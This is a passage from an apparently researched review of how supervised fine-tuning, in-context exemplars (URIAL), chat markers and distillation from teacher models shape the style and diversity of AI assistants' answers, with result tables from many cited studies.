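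More recent work suggests that the examples should also match the model that learns from them. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) reports that fine-tuning works better when developers select the existing answers that best fit the base model. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a mismatch can make a model much worse. They trained Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to reason at length, on answers from the larger GPT-OSS-120B, and its score on a test of contest programming fell from 18.75 to 8.73. They then had the larger model write only the parts that solved the problem, while Qwen wrote the connecting phrases, such as "Okay, let's see", and the whole final answer. After training on these mixed answers, Qwen scored 25.43.

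These results suggest keeping a model's existing style rather than imposing a universal template. But if base models have learned similar layouts from similar web text, choosing examples that fit each model would keep their layouts similar.

Uniformity can also hurt performance when it extends to the reasoning itself. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) trained one model on correct solutions selected for similar routes to the answer and another on correct solutions selected for varied routes, then gave both the same reinforcement learning. On kinds of puzzle absent from the demonstrations, the success rate within eight attempts was 16.9 percentage points higher for the model trained on varied routes. Their measure of variety is meant to ignore wording and formatting, so the finding doesn't count against a uniform layout. A developer could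 vary the solution methods in the demonstrations while keeping the writing style uniform.

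## Switching the style on and off without retraining: URIAL and chat markers

Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a base model can already write in an assistant's style. If so, a few examples in the prompt might bring out that style without training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* with a method called URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment). Yun, An and colleagues (2025) did roughly the reverse in *The Price of Format*, removing the chat markers from the prompts of models already trained as assistants. Neither experiment changed the model's parameters, so any systematic change in the answers had to come from the prompt.

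### Where a tuned model departs from its base

Lin and colleagues began by comparing base models with their tuned versions, one token at a time:

1. Give a question to the tuned model and record its answer, taking the most probable token at every step.
2. For each position in that answer, give the base model the question and everything the tuned model wrote before that position.
3. Rank all possible next tokens by the probability the base model gives them.
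4. Find the rank of the token that the tuned model actually wrote.

A position is "unshifted" if the chat model's token ranks first in the base model's predictions, "marginal" if it ranks second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks lower. The researchers compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version this way on 1,000 questions. On average, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were the base model's first choice and 92.2% were in its top three, so 7.8% were shifted.

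In one example, the chat model was asked who created Superman and described the creators as "two American comic book artists". For the last word, the base model's most likely option was "writers", at 58%. "Artists" came third, at 13%, so the position counts as marginal. The chat model gave the two words almost equal probability.

The shifted tokens included "Thank", "However", the "Here" of "Here are some", the numeral 1 at the start of a list, and the first piece of "Remember", which leads into a closing reminder. Apart from words of refusal such as "sorry" and "cannot", these tokens largely belong to the pattern of opening, list and closing. Lin and colleagues found similar words in three pairs of models. Of the tuned models, only Llama 2 Chat had gone through RLHF. The other two had gone through SFT alone, which is evidently enough to produce such shifts.

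The differences were also largest at the start of an answer. After about five tokens, the tuned model's next token ranked, on average, among the base model's top five.

However, the high agreement partly reflects the method, because the base model always predicts the next token from the tuned model's earlier words. On its own, a base model might never begin an answer about basil with "Here are the most common ones:", but after that line, a list marker is the obvious next token. Every later bullet could then count as unshifted, even if the base model would not have written a list on its own. The 7.8% of tokens that do shift amount to about 20 in a 250-token answer, and any of them might send the answer in a different direction. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a few early choices steer an answer than that tuning changes little.

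Chen and colleagues, who retrained only the last layer of a base model, also found that the base and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens. The new last layer removed nearly all of the difference there, but less of it later on. In their pastry problem, the base model had its own layout, with the headings "Solution", "Explanation" and "Hints", and tuning replaced it with the chat model's numbered steps.

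### Three exemplars in the prompt

If the opening steers the rest, a prompt that makes the right opening likely should bring the rest with it. Lin and colleagues wrote three exemplars and placed them before every question. Their template had three parts:

- Restate the question in an engaging way.
- Where appropriate, list the points in the form "[n]. [topic]: [details]".
- Close with a short summary paragraph.

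The URIAL paper took the pattern for its example answers from ChatGPT. It notes that ChatGPT and similar assistants often wrote lists, and presumes that human feedback had taught them to.

The exemplar about types of renewable energy follows the template most closely. It opens with a greeting, introduces "some of the most common types", and gives a numbered list of five, each with its name, a colon and an explanation. It ends with the point that each type has advantages and challenges. Another exemplar gives a detective six numbered ways to question a suspect lawfully, then a reminder that begins with "Remember". The last is a polite refusal, without a list, to help someone torture a friend who stole money. The whole prompt, including some general instructions to the assistant, is 1,011 tokens long.

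The three comparison conditions used no examples, plainly written examples, or examples retrieved for their similarity to each question. A plain answer to the energy question would be a list such as "Solar energy, wind energy". OpenAI's models then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including safety.

| Model and prompt | Average score | Average without safety | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
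| Llama 2 7B, no examples | 2.90 | 3.16 | 162 |
| Llama 2 7B, plain examples | 3.18 | 3.42 | 87 |
| Llama 2 7B, retrieved examples | 3.72 | 4.03 | 157 |
| Llama 2 7B, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.34 | 200 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4.47 | 4.36 | 247 |

Safety aside, the base model with three exemplars scored almost as high as the version Meta trained with SFT and RLHF. With stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than the official tuned versions, 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral 7B and 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 70B scored 4.62 with only the renewable energy exemplar.

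The printed answers show how closely the models could follow the template. Asked for an original twist in a murder mystery, Llama 2 70B wrote a greeting, ten numbered twists and a closing line. The last six twists all begin "The killer is revealed to be someone who was", and five of them differ only in the final words. GPT-4 gave this answer the maximum score for depth.

But the models didn't always use lists. When a user thanked Llama 2 7B for a cocktail recipe, it replied in two short sentences. Mistral 7B answered a question about Facebook's name change in two paragraphs, though it finished with "Is there anything else you would like to know?", the exact sentence that ends the detective exemplar.

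### How much of the gain came from style

Besides its layout, URIAL differs from the plain examples by adding a system prompt, a block of general instructions adapted from Llama 2 Chat, which asks for answers that are "well-structured and provide detailed information". Its answers were more than twice as long as those that followed plain examples. GPT-4 scored five of the six qualities under instructions that defined clarity partly as good structure and depth as detail, so it may have rewarded the template regardless of content. ChatGPT scored the sixth, safety, which accounts for a third of URIAL's gain over plain examples. The refusal exemplar and the instructions against harmful content probably raised that score more than numbered lists did.

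People also compared URIAL's answers with those of tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B on 100 questions. They judged 71% of the comparisons to be ties for Mistral and 75% for Llama, and preferred URIAL in most of the rest. This supports the claim that URIAL can match tuning, but they did not compare URIAL with plain examples, which would have been a better test of style.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested the parts of the URIAL prompt separately on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 marks each answer out of 10. Removing the system prompt's general instructions hardly changed Mistral 7B's scores, so those instructions weren't responsible for the gain on this test.

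The sampling settings mattered a lot, however. With greedy decoding and a repetition penalty, the base model scored 6.61 on first questions without exemplars, compared with 7.00 for URIAL. Lin and colleagues used similar settings for all their base models, so the settings can't explain the differences within their table. But the exemplars' benefit looks much smaller on MT-Bench than in Lin and colleagues' own evaluation.

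Zhao and colleagues also varied the pairing of questions and answers in the exemplars.

| Exemplars in the prompt | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with answers to others of the same kind | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Questions with answers to others of a different kind | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

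The answers alone produced nearly the full benefit, as one would expect if the model mainly copies a way of answering. Wrong answers did far less damage when they came from the same kind of question, such as one coding answer in place of another. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to style, since an answer of the same kind has a suitable form. Such an answer is also closer in content, so the test doesn't fully separate style from content.

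Exemplars do not fully replace training. Zhao and colleagues compared nine base models using URIAL with their tuned versions, and the base models scored lower on the follow-up question every time. Llama 3 70B scored 5.09 with URIAL and 8.51 when tuned. The exemplars contained only single exchanges, and the gap narrowed when the team extended them to two exchanges. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on follow-up questions from 5.31 to 6.44. LIMA improved similarly after training on thirty conversations.

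Some models also failed to respond to the exemplars. Chen and colleagues report that URIAL consistently failed on a Qwen base model, which often produced only the token that ends an answer. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat until 96% of its answers to harmful requests received the worst possible rating. URIAL's exemplars reduced this only to 93%, while a correction to the model's output scores, extracted before the fine-tuning, reduced it to 8%. A prompt can apparently bring out a style only when the model still gives that style a reasonable probability.

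### Taking the markers away

Yun and colleagues suspected that chat markers had become a strong cue for a narrow range of answers. To test this, they gave five open models the same requests both with the usual markers and as bare instructions. The models were Llama 3 8B Instruct, Tülu 3 8B SFT, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Phi 3.5 mini.

The nine tasks fell into three groups. One used everyday and factual questions, along with sets of words to work into a sentence, and another asked for stories. For these six tasks the researchers took ten answers to each of 512 prompts, at temperature 1, and calculated

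$$D = \operatorname{avg}_{n}\,\operatorname{avg}_{i<j}\left(1 - \cos\left(e_i^{(n)}, e_j^{(n)}\right)\right)$$

Here e_i^(n) is the embedding of the i-th answer to prompt n. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so D is zero if a model's ten answers have identical embeddings, and it grows as they move apart. The formula compares each model only with itself, so it measures intra-model repetition.

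The remaining tasks were to produce a news item, a travel recommendation or a book recommendation. GPT-4o labelled the topic, place or title in each of 1,024 answers, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels, which is higher when the answers are spread more evenly over more labels. They define this score as normalised, which would keep it between 0 and 1, but some of the book scores are above 4. The travel and book figures can't be on the stated scale, but they can still be used to compare two prompts within a task.

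The scores for everyday questions and for five-sentence stories are typical of the results.

| Model | Questions, with markers | Questions, without | Stories, with markers | Stories, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

Yun and colleagues call the effect consistent, and diversity was higher without markers in 41 of the 45 comparisons. The four exceptions were Llama on making sentences from given words, Tülu on travel, and Qwen on news and on books.

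Other ways of adding variety were less reliable. A higher temperature made answers more diverse, but less so when the markers were present. In a test with a smaller Llama model, asking for diversity raised the story score only from 0.20 to 0.23, while removing the markers raised it to 0.38. Asking for diversity worked better than removing the markers for travel recommendations, but it made book recommendations less varied.

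To find out what the models were responding to, the researchers simplified the prompt in four steps:

1. The model's own markers.
2. Invented markers in the same places, with no meaning for the model.
3. The plain words "user:" and "assistant:".
4. The instruction alone.

They tried these on three models and three tasks. Invented markers increased diversity only a little. Plain labels produced more diversity than either kind of marker, but still much less than the bare instruction. Anything that looks like a conversation therefore seems to act as a cue to some degree, not just a few special tokens. Qwen's results are harder to interpret because its prompt with markers also includes a sentence telling the model it is a helpful assistant, which the bare prompt omits.

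The markers also made the models more certain of each token. Yun and colleagues followed 128 instructions through the first 50 tokens of the answer and measured the entropy of the model's probabilities at each step:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Here p_t(v) is the probability of token v at step t. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a choice at 90% to 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Entropy was lower with the markers, including early in the answer, where Lin and colleagues found the largest differences between base and tuned models.

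### Variety or loss of direction

The extra diversity may instead arise because models without markers stop treating the text as a request, and an embedding can't distinguish an original story from an irrelevant one. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) report that models with markers often responded to "Let's think step by step" by asking what the user would like to think through. Without markers, the models continued the text, on subjects from programming to religion. From 1.9% (DeepSeek models) to 10.3% (Qwen models) of the outputs broke down into repeated phrases.

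Some of the variety does seem genuine. Kwon and Zou asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time. With chat markers, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without them, answers also compared it to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, took more care to keep the models on task. They gave five tuned models story ideas from Reddit, each with the first 20 tokens of a human-written story to continue. Stories written with chat markers were less diverse than those written from a plain prompt in every comparison except the one of wording in Llama 3.1 8B's stories. Both conditions used human-written openings, so the markers must affect more than a model's first few words. However, the prompts differed slightly, since one was an instruction to write a story and the other was a statement that a story followed.

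Removing the markers to make answers more diverse can also lower their quality. Yun and colleagues used a reward model to compare answers to 805 general questions, and it gave higher ratings to answers written with markers. Users who want a correct answer more than an unusual one may be better off keeping the markers.

### Training with and without markers

Yun and colleagues tested whether a model needs markers to answer well or only needs the format it was trained on. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on demonstrations from the Tülu 3 project, once with markers and once without. They then gave the model trained with markers prompts with and without them.

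| Training | Prompt | Diversity on questions | Diversity on stories | Maths | Following exact instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With markers | With markers | 0.46 | 0.36 | 39% | 31% |
| With markers | Without | 0.52 | 0.47 | 24% | 16% |
| Without | Without | 0.59 | 0.40 | 44% | 31% |

The drop in maths and in following instructions came from the mismatch between training and use, since the model trained and used without markers did at least as well as the one trained and used with them. Its output was also more diverse on eight of the nine tasks. A mismatch doesn't lower performance on every kind of work. On a programming test, the model trained with markers solved 30% of the problems without them and only 16% with them.

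The story scores are harder to interpret. The model trained with markers scored 0.36, or 0.47 when the markers were removed after training. The model trained without markers scored 0.40, closer to the first figure. One possible explanation is that the demonstrations narrow a model's stories either way, and the model learns to associate the narrowing with whatever cues are available. Markers would become the main cue when present, so removing them would partly reverse the narrowing. A model trained without them would treat the request itself as the cue. However, these results come from one small model, and differences of a few hundredths may not mean much.

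These results concern layout only indirectly, because the main scores measure meaning and topic. Yun and colleagues also checked a few crude features of structure in the news task, and found that answers without markers varied more in length, number of sentences and share of content words. But they did not count lists or headings, and a bulleted list can be the same length as a paragraph. The evidence supports the claim that markers make a model repeat its ideas. It is plausible that they also bring on the model's usual layout, but this still needs a direct test.

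### What a prompt can reveal about training

In both experiments, context selects a style that the model can already produce. Three exemplars were enough to make models with no assistant training produce the full pattern of greeting, list and summary, and tuned models could still give a wider range of answers than they normally do. The chat markers contain none of this pattern, so they can trigger it only because they accompanied the answers that the model learned from.

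SFT alone seems to be enough to create that trigger. Tülu 3 8B SFT had no preference optimization, and Lin and colleagues describe Mistral 7B Instruct as an SFT model too. Both gave more varied stories without chat markers, with Mistral's score rising from 0.21 to 0.47. Preference optimization may strengthen the effect, but comparing different companies' models is a poor way to test this because their demonstrations also differ.

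Neither experiment can show where a commercial assistant's style came from. Lin and colleagues copied their template from ChatGPT, so their results show that a base model can imitate ChatGPT's habits, but not how ChatGPT acquired them. A base model would probably imitate other styles shown in its prompt too, so the imitation isn't evidence that a style comes from assistant training. An ordinary user also can't repeat the marker experiment on a commercial assistant, because the company's software adds the markers to every message.

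## Training on another model's answers: the ChatGPT imitation study and its successors

URIAL's exemplars gave a base model ChatGPT's layout only while they stayed in the prompt. A developer can make that layout permanent by training the model on ChatGPT's answers. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's output. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) describes the usual method for SFT, in which developers keep the prompts from an existing dataset, replace the answers with the teacher's, and train the student on those. The student therefore learns the teacher's bullet points and closing summaries along with its facts. The teacher answers each prompt only once, and developers can reuse its answers for any number of students.

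### From seed examples to shared conversations

Self-Instruct (2022) started with a small set of demonstrations and had a language model write more. Alpaca, the 2023 model that did worse than LIMA in human comparisons, learned from a stronger model's answers. Vicuna, another 2023 model, learned from conversations posted on ShareGPT, a website for sharing chats with ChatGPT. GPT-4, used as the judge, rated Vicuna at 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

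The shared conversations were free and contained real users' questions, but every answer came from the same assistant. People may also have posted mostly the conversations that impressed them.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested whether models trained on ChatGPT's answers were as good as they seemed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Their main dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on public Discord servers.

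The student models were trained with SFT and no preference optimization. But ChatGPT had gone through RLHF, so a student could pick up a habit that ChatGPT had acquired through RLHF. Demonstrations and preference optimization can therefore both contribute to the same layout, because one model's preference training can shape the demonstrations used to train another.

### Almost as close as a second ChatGPT answer

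The researchers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts, using three amounts of training data. Because ChatGPT doesn't answer the same way every time, they also compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first, as a rough upper limit on similarity.

| | LLaMA before imitation | 20 million tokens | 80 million | 150 million | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
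| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length with ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

After training on 150 million tokens, the student model matched ChatGPT's use of lists almost as often as ChatGPT matched itself, and its use of lists was still rising. Its tone was already as authoritative as ChatGPT's after 20 million tokens.

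Two things make the list figures harder to interpret. First, LLaMA often failed to follow instructions before the training, and a response that doesn't address the question is unlikely to match the layout of ChatGPT's answer. Part of the rise from 13% must therefore come from learning to answer the question. Second, the figures cover only prompts where ChatGPT used a list, so a student that put a list in every answer would score 100%. The correlation in length suggests that the student adapted to the prompt, but the table can't show whether it left out lists when ChatGPT did.

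The students also learned to refuse requests as ChatGPT does, so those trained on more imitation data wrote less toxic text on a test designed to provoke it.

### The right layout with the wrong facts

One of the paper's examples is a question about how "actor-critic" improves on REINFORCE, another reinforcement learning method. Actor-critic adds a second component, the critic, which estimates how promising a situation is. ChatGPT and the student both give an overview, a list of differences (three numbered in ChatGPT's answer, four bulleted in the student's), and a closing paragraph that begins "Overall, actor-critic algorithms". But the student wrongly states that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, although the standard method has no critic. Gudibande and colleagues judge ChatGPT's answer mostly correct and the student's completely inaccurate.

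In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, 71 crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Like LIMA's figure, this one counts ties as well as wins. Each pair of answers got three ratings. The researchers left out programming prompts because crowd workers couldn't reliably check the answers. More imitation data hardly changed the ratings, but a larger base model raised them. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

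The results were very different on Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Imitation data | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

The broad mix made the students write like ChatGPT, but their scores on factual questions fell. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the conversational style of the training data conflicts with the format of the tests. Natural Questions accepts only an exact match with the expected answer, such as "Frank Sinatra", and a student that has learned to open with an overview may put the name in the middle of a sentence. Part of the drop from 17 to 10 may therefore come from the effect of style on scoring rather than from lost knowledge. The narrow dataset taught the students to answer in a few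 words, so some of its gain may also come from format.

Scoring probably doesn't explain everything, though. Training on the broad mix did not improve results on any benchmark the researchers tried, including tests of general knowledge and programming. That fits how SFT works, since a layout recurs far more often in the examples than any one fact.

### Why developers still use model-written answers

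Despite their paper's title, Gudibande and colleagues recommend imitation to developers who have a strong base model and want to avoid paying for demonstrations. They write that a group can easily copy the manner of another group's assistant if their base models are equally good. Base models have improved greatly since 2023, so gaps in their knowledge are now less of an obstacle.

Imitation also works well for narrow tasks, as the results with the 6,000 factual questions suggested. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), a distilled open model trained on 2,000 examples matched GPT-4o at extracting one kind of finding from radiology reports.

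*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open assistants from the Allen Institute for AI, notes that synthetic data is also cheaper than human writing and that developers can customise it. The paper warns that models tend to fall into repetitive patterns. To counter this, the team had GPT-4o write prompts from the viewpoint of about 250,000 invented personas, such as a machine learning researcher. Personas make the questions more varied, but GPT-4o can still answer all of them in the same layout.

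Models may also learn more from text that resembles their own. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, trained Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 13B Chat on problems with either human solutions or solutions from a stronger model. They used perplexity to measure how familiar a solution was to the student before training:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

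Perplexity is the exponential of the average SFT loss per token, so a lower value means that the text is more predictable to the student. Both students had lower perplexity on model-written solutions than on human-written ones, and they scored higher on grade-school maths after training on the model-written solutions.

| Solutions used in training | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 35.0% |
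| Human | 43.4% | 36.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4 | 59.7% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4, asked to go step by step | 57.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4, expanding the human solution | 50.6% | 39.6% |

Training on the human solutions was barely better than no training. Extra detail doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-4's plain solutions worked better than its expansions of the human ones, though they averaged 180 tokens and the expansions 315. Training on human algebra solutions even lowered Mistral's score on these grade-school problems to 26.4%, while GPT-4's algebra solutions raised it to 55.3%. Llama 2 gained less from model-written text, and on one programming test it gained almost nothing from GPT-4's answers.

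The result may be partly circular, because both students were already assistants and their earlier training could be why an assistant's writing was familiar to them. If so, each round of training on assistant-style answers would make further answers in that style the easiest material to learn from. The consistent style that Li and colleagues found in GPT-3.5's answers would add to the effect.

Some human writing may still be worth keeping. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024), replacing the first 90% of human examples with synthetic ones often lowered performance less than replacing the last 10%. Data that was 2.5% human gave better results than purely synthetic data. However, these tests measured performance on set tasks, and a few human examples may do little to make layouts more varied.

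### Who writes the demonstrations now

*Tulu 3* and a later report from the same institute, *Olmo 3* (2025), list their training data in enough detail to show who wrote much of it. The shares below come from adding up the datasets in each mix.

| Training data | Demonstrations | Writer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 939,344 | GPT-4o | At least 32% |
| | | GPT-4, in conversations with real users | 11% |
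| | | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% |
| | | People, in two collections of chat answers | 2% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 2,268,468 | QwQ-32B | 78% |
| | | DeepSeek R1 | 12% |

The Tülu team generally kept an existing answer if a person or a leading model had written it, and replaced those from weaker models with answers from GPT-4o. Most of the remaining data came from public collections, including sets of standard language tasks, programming problems and multilingual examples.

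Olmo 3 Think is a reasoning model, so its demonstrations contain a long chain of reasoning before the answer. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, supplied such a large share partly because the mix is mainly maths and code, with up to 16 different solutions to the same problem. DeepSeek R1 was the more important teacher for everyday conversation because it answered all the chat prompts. About 6,800 of those prompts came from OpenAssistant, where volunteers had already written answers, but the Olmo team used R1's instead.

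The team built a separate model, Olmo 3 Instruct, for everyday questions that don't need long reasoning. Its SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and used another 2.15 million demonstrations. The team replaced answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. Another 228,000 examples of using tools such as web search came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 families. If OpenAI changes the layout its models tend to use, replacing old answers in this way could pass the change on to Olmo.

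Both teams filtered out answers that mentioned other AI developers, and the Olmo team also removed reasoning with too many Chinese characters. Like LAION's search for stock phrases, these filters can detect a teacher model's name but not the way it lays out answers.

Further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B made Olmo 3 Think worse, which its developers took as a sign that the model was close to the limit of what it could learn by imitation. Qwen3 32B's answers still improved the model when the developers then used them as the preferred responses in DPO pairs, with answers from a much smaller Qwen model as the rejected responses.

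Other recent developers also use model-written data but give fewer details about which models wrote it. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes coding demonstrations from an open-source teacher model, and a large part of the SFT data is synthetic. *Motif 3* (2026) reports an SFT dataset drawn mainly from Nvidia's Nemotron datasets, with additional synthetic examples.

Once a team publishes its demonstrations, other teams can train on them without using the teacher model. *Puro-2B* (2026) fine-tuned small models on about 265,000 conversations from a Tülu 3 mix. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adopted Olmo 3's SFT recipe, with 2.1 million examples. One teacher's habits and one team's choice of teacher can spread widely this way.

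Some of this material now enters training before SFT. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), Nvidia's SFT-style data makes up 6.7% of the pretraining mix: 4.1% for maths, 1.5% for code and 1.1% for general tasks. A base model trained on such a mix has already learned from demonstration-like text, so if it produces an assistant's layout unprompted, the layout may not have come from ordinary web pages.

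These counts show who wrote the answers but not how the answers were laid out. A mix with one dominant teacher could still contain many layouts if the teacher adapts the layout to each request.

### Tracing a student to its teacher

If a student model inherits its teacher's style, its answers should reveal the teacher. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2 on answers from five open models and tried to match each student to its teacher. Similarity in wording was almost useless, but grammar worked better. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "yellow lower leaves" and "cheap wooden chairs" both became adjective, adjective, noun. A simple classifier based on 50 common four-word patterns of this kind identified the right teacher about 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. On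 general instructions, however, short sequences of actual words did slightly better than grammar.

Most released models go through more training after distillation, which might hide the teacher's influence. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, developed a method for this case. They average the grammatical patterns in each candidate teacher's answers into a profile and drop the patterns that all candidates use about equally often. They then score a student S against a candidate T over N prompts:

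$$Z(S,T) = \frac{1}{\sigma(T)} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\delta_i(S,T) - \mu_i(T)\right]$$

Here δ_i(S,T) is the distance between the student's answer to prompt i and T's profile, μ_i(T) is the average distance between the other candidates' answers to that prompt and the same profile, and σ(T) is the spread of those other distances. The candidate with the lowest score is the most likely teacher. Subtracting μ_i(T) corrects for candidates whose writing is close to everyone's, since a student's closeness to them is weak evidence that they taught it.

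Jang and colleagues tested twelve public models descended from two students of DeepSeek R1. Ten of the twelve had since gone through reward-based or self-play training with no further R1 answers. Their method identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve on each of four sets of prompts, and correctly ruled it out for the two base models. On conversational prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues' method identified R1 for only one of the twelve. In thirteen other public training histories, the teacher's patterns appeared after supervised fine-tuning on its answers and were still detectable at every later stage on a set of maths prompts. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning evidently don't always erase what a student learned by imitation.

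These are sentence-level patterns, so they are only indirect evidence about headings and lists. A match also doesn't show that the teacher introduced the pattern. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traced a distilled model's sentences back to the teacher or to the student before distillation, and found that both could already have produced some of them. Distillation had only made those sentences more likely, much as Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis would predict.

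A student may also vary less than its teacher. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a coding model trained on records of Claude's work. The student used the same types of action as Claude but relied more on a few of them, and the entropy of its choices was 0.41 bits lower. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and it measures actions, not prose. If the same thing happens with layout, each generation of synthetic demonstrations could be more uniform than the last.

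Tracing has limits as evidence. Jang and colleagues found that further SFT on other data can make an earlier teacher impossible to recover, so a failed match doesn't prove that a developer never used that teacher's answers. Accuracy also fell sharply when the candidates included closely related models. Successive releases from one company, or models linked by distillation, can write too much alike for the method to identify the teacher.

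## Do different models say the same things? The Artificial Hivemind study and its critics

Developers often train assistants on answers from the same few teacher models, so those assistants might share ideas as well as layouts. Jiang and colleagues looked for shared ideas in answers from more than 70 models. They concluded that each model repeats itself and that different models give strikingly similar answers, an effect they called the "Artificial Hivemind". NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, named the study one of its four best papers of 2025. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed three of its central results and argued that the published evidence doesn't establish the effect.

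### A hundred prompts, fifty answers each

Jiang and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They kept harmless English prompts of 15 to 200 characters that users had sent to GPT-4 models, then had GPT-4o separate requests with many good answers from those with only one. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 open-ended prompts. Raters checked 100 of these, and a majority agreed that 89 were open-ended.

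For the main experiment, the researchers chose 100 representative prompts, including requests for a joke, a motto and a 30-word essay on global warming. They sampled 50 answers to each prompt from every model at temperature 1, and reported results for 25 of the models in the main paper. They compared answers by embedding similarity, which is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning.

- **Within one model:** In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8.
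- **Between models:** The average similarity for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.
- **Among the closest answers:** The 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to a prompt came from about eight different models on average.

In a test of 42 models, rewording a prompt only slightly reduced the similarity of answers. Similarity averaged 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to a prompt and its paraphrase. Answers were also only slightly more varied for more open prompts. Average similarity was 0.800 for prompts that at least one rater thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 for the rest.

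If different models produce similar ideas, developers who use several teachers to vary their synthetic demonstrations may get less variety than they expect. Jiang and colleagues give this warning, but they didn't test what causes the similarity.

### One dominant metaphor

The study's best-known example is the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time". Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers on a two-dimensional chart and originally described two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

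Schaeffer and colleagues tested this description on two sets of answers. They collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, most of them newer than the models in the original study. Jiang and colleagues also shared 2,150 of the original answers with them, which came from 43 open models.

Embeddings have far more dimensions than a chart can show. The two plotted dimensions captured only about a third of the variation in the new answers and less than a fifth in the original ones. Three clustering methods, applied to many more dimensions, found 42, 5 and 4 clusters in the original answers. But the counts depend heavily on the method and its settings, and some coarse settings gave exactly two clusters.

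A more direct test is to read the metaphors. Claude Fable 5, which wrote none of the answers, labelled what each answer compared time to. In the new set, the shares below add up to more than 100% because some answers contained several metaphors.

| Time compared to | 15 mostly newer models | 43 original models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
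| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

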